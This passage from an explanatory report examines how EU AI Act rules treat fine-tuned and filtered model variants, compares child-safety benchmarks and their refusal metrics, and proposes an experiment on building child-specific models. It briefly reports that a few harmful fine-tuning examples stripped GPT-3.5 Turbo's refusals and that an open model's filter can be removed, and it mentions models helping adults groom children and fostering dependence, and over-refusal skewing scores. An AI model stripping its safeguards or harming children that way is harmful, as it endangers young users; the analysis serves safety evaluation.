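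The code has no separate conditions for derived models. Its glossary treats variants with different fine-tuning or safeguards as versions of one model, but each comparison is between two specific versions. Fable 5 should qualify easily with Mythos 5 as the reference, since it has the same weights and more filters. Mythos 5 shouldn't qualify with Fable 5 as the reference, because removing filters foreseeably increases the risk. However, companies don't always examine the less restricted version as closely. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations have focused on standard releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently.

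Fine-tuned versions are harder to judge because training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without raising its score on any ability test. A less safe version could therefore meet the condition on scores. The condition on known differences should rule out such a version, but only if the company looks for the problem or accepts that it was foreseeable. Under the European Commission's code, companies must also update their reports when further training or a new use materially changes a model. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

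Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A children's chatbot could be similarly safe to the original model on all four and still give terrible advice to a child.

### The one-third line

A different rule applies when a company modifies somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls the threshold for a significant change, one third of the original training compute, an "indicative rule of thumb". The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the fraction since July 2025. Orrick explains that even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

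A company often won't know how much compute the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Almost no fine-tuned version will reach either figure. KIDLlama, the children's model that Arif and colleagues made, started from a model with 8 billion parameters and went through about 22,000 examples three times. If each example was 500 tokens long, this took about

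6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 20,000 times higher. KIDLlama's later training with rewards would narrow the gap, but not nearly enough to close it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

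A compute test has advantages. A company can work out the result before it starts training, and a clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot on its leaflets doesn't have to document a model it knows little about. Adding a major new ability usually takes a lot of training, too.

But compute is a poor measure of changes in safety. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and removing the filter from an open-weight model requires no training. Because the compute threshold is only a presumption, a modification that uses little compute but greatly increases a systemic risk might still count as significant. In practice, a company well below the threshold has little reason to check whether its modification does.

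Training a separate model wouldn't necessarily bring more scrutiny. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10²³ operations. Training the hypothetical children's model with 3 billion parameters would take 5.4 × 10²¹, so it would also fall below that threshold.

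The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who has to do the paperwork, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the original safety tests still apply. A short retest after any change to the weights would be a better rule for that. Enforcement has only just begun. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

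### Testing chatbots with child users

The legal tests mostly don't cover children, so a company making a children's version has to find other tests. Researchers have published several benchmarks, but these differ in what counts as a good answer.

Khoo and colleagues, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, based *MinorBench* partly on logs of pupils using classroom chatbots. The pupils had asked about sex, bombs and pickpocketing a teacher, and one asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The benchmark covers six subjects, including self-harm and drugs, and measures how often a model refuses. These are the rates for the other four models in the study, all from 2024 or early 2025:

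| Model | Assistant for children | Maths only | Maths only, with safe and age-appropriate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 76.6% | 44.1% |

Asking for safe and age-appropriate answers made every model refuse less often. The models may have become less safe, or they may have started giving gentle answers, which the benchmark counts as failures. The high scores in the middle column are also ambiguous. All the questions were meant to be refused, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%, and a maths tutor that refuses every other subject can score well without recognising danger.

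KIDBench, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, counts a refusal without adequate guidance as a failure. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm failed in this way. *MinorBench* would count most of those answers as successes. KIDBench's standard is better for a child in trouble.

KIDBench tests models with 500 questions for ages 7 to 11 and with simulated five-turn conversations. The questions fall into ten categories, some of them harmless. Models' scores declined during a conversation, and telling them the child's age didn't significantly slow the decline. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, mostly because smaller models did badly. A single AI judge gave all these scores, and the researchers haven't calibrated it directly against experts. A language model also played the children in the conversations, and human reviewers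 found only 70% of its questions clearly childlike.

Other benchmarks cover different ages and dangers. In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025) tested eight families of models on prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and found serious safety deficiencies. SproutBench and ChildSafe compare stages of development, and KORA simulates conversations with several age groups, with and without telling the model the user is a child. *CAREBench* (2026) tests whether models encourage unhealthy dependence in young users and whether they help adults groom children. Results varied widely between categories, and models had persistent trouble with relationships and dependence. But the benchmark uses single messages in English, so it can't detect dependence that builds up over weeks.

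These benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. If a model passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on KIDBench's 500 questions would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million similar questions.

### The comparison nobody has run

Nobody appears to have compared all the ways of making a restricted version for one audience, using the same tests and at equal cost. Researchers have compared several unlearning methods on one model, and several pretraining corpora at one size. But each study uses its own models and tests, so a company can't tell whether $100,000 would be better spent on a filter, fine-tuning or a separate model.

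To run the experiment, researchers could choose children aged 7 to 11 as the intended users and an open model with a public pretraining corpus. They would restrict copies of the model by system prompt, filter, fine-tuning and unlearning, distil another version, and pretrain a separate model on selected text. They would test all of these models and the unrestricted original with the same unpublished questions, long conversations and jailbreaks, including plenty of harmless questions to catch models that refuse too much. Child psychologists would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

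Making the costs equal is harder than it sounds, because the company pays for training once but pays for every answer:

total computing = training + (operations per token × tokens generated)

Fine-tuning the invented flagship takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and each token it generates takes about 2 × 10¹¹. Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter children's model takes 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, but each token takes only 6 × 10⁹. The totals are equal after about 28 billion generated tokens, or roughly 90 million answers of 300 tokens. Beyond that, the separate model takes less computation overall, and the company could use the difference to make it larger. The researchers would therefore have to decide in advance how much use by children to assume.

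The experiment could also measure how well the original's tests predict a version's failures:

carry-over rate = questions that both models fail / questions that the original fails

Suppose the original fails 100 of 1,000 questions, and a fine-tuned version and a separate model each fail 60. If 50 of the original's failures recur in the fine-tuned version and 10 recur in the separate model, their carry-over rates are 50% and 10%. Although the two have the same score, the original's tests would have revealed 50 of the fine-tuned version's 60 failures but only 10 of the separate model's.

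The experiment would have to repeat each method several times, since two training runs with the same recipe can produce different results. At the prices used earlier, pretraining the small model would cost about $90,000 per run, which a well-funded university group could afford. Including a leading commercial flagship would be much harder, because only its developer can retrain it or filter its pretraining corpus.
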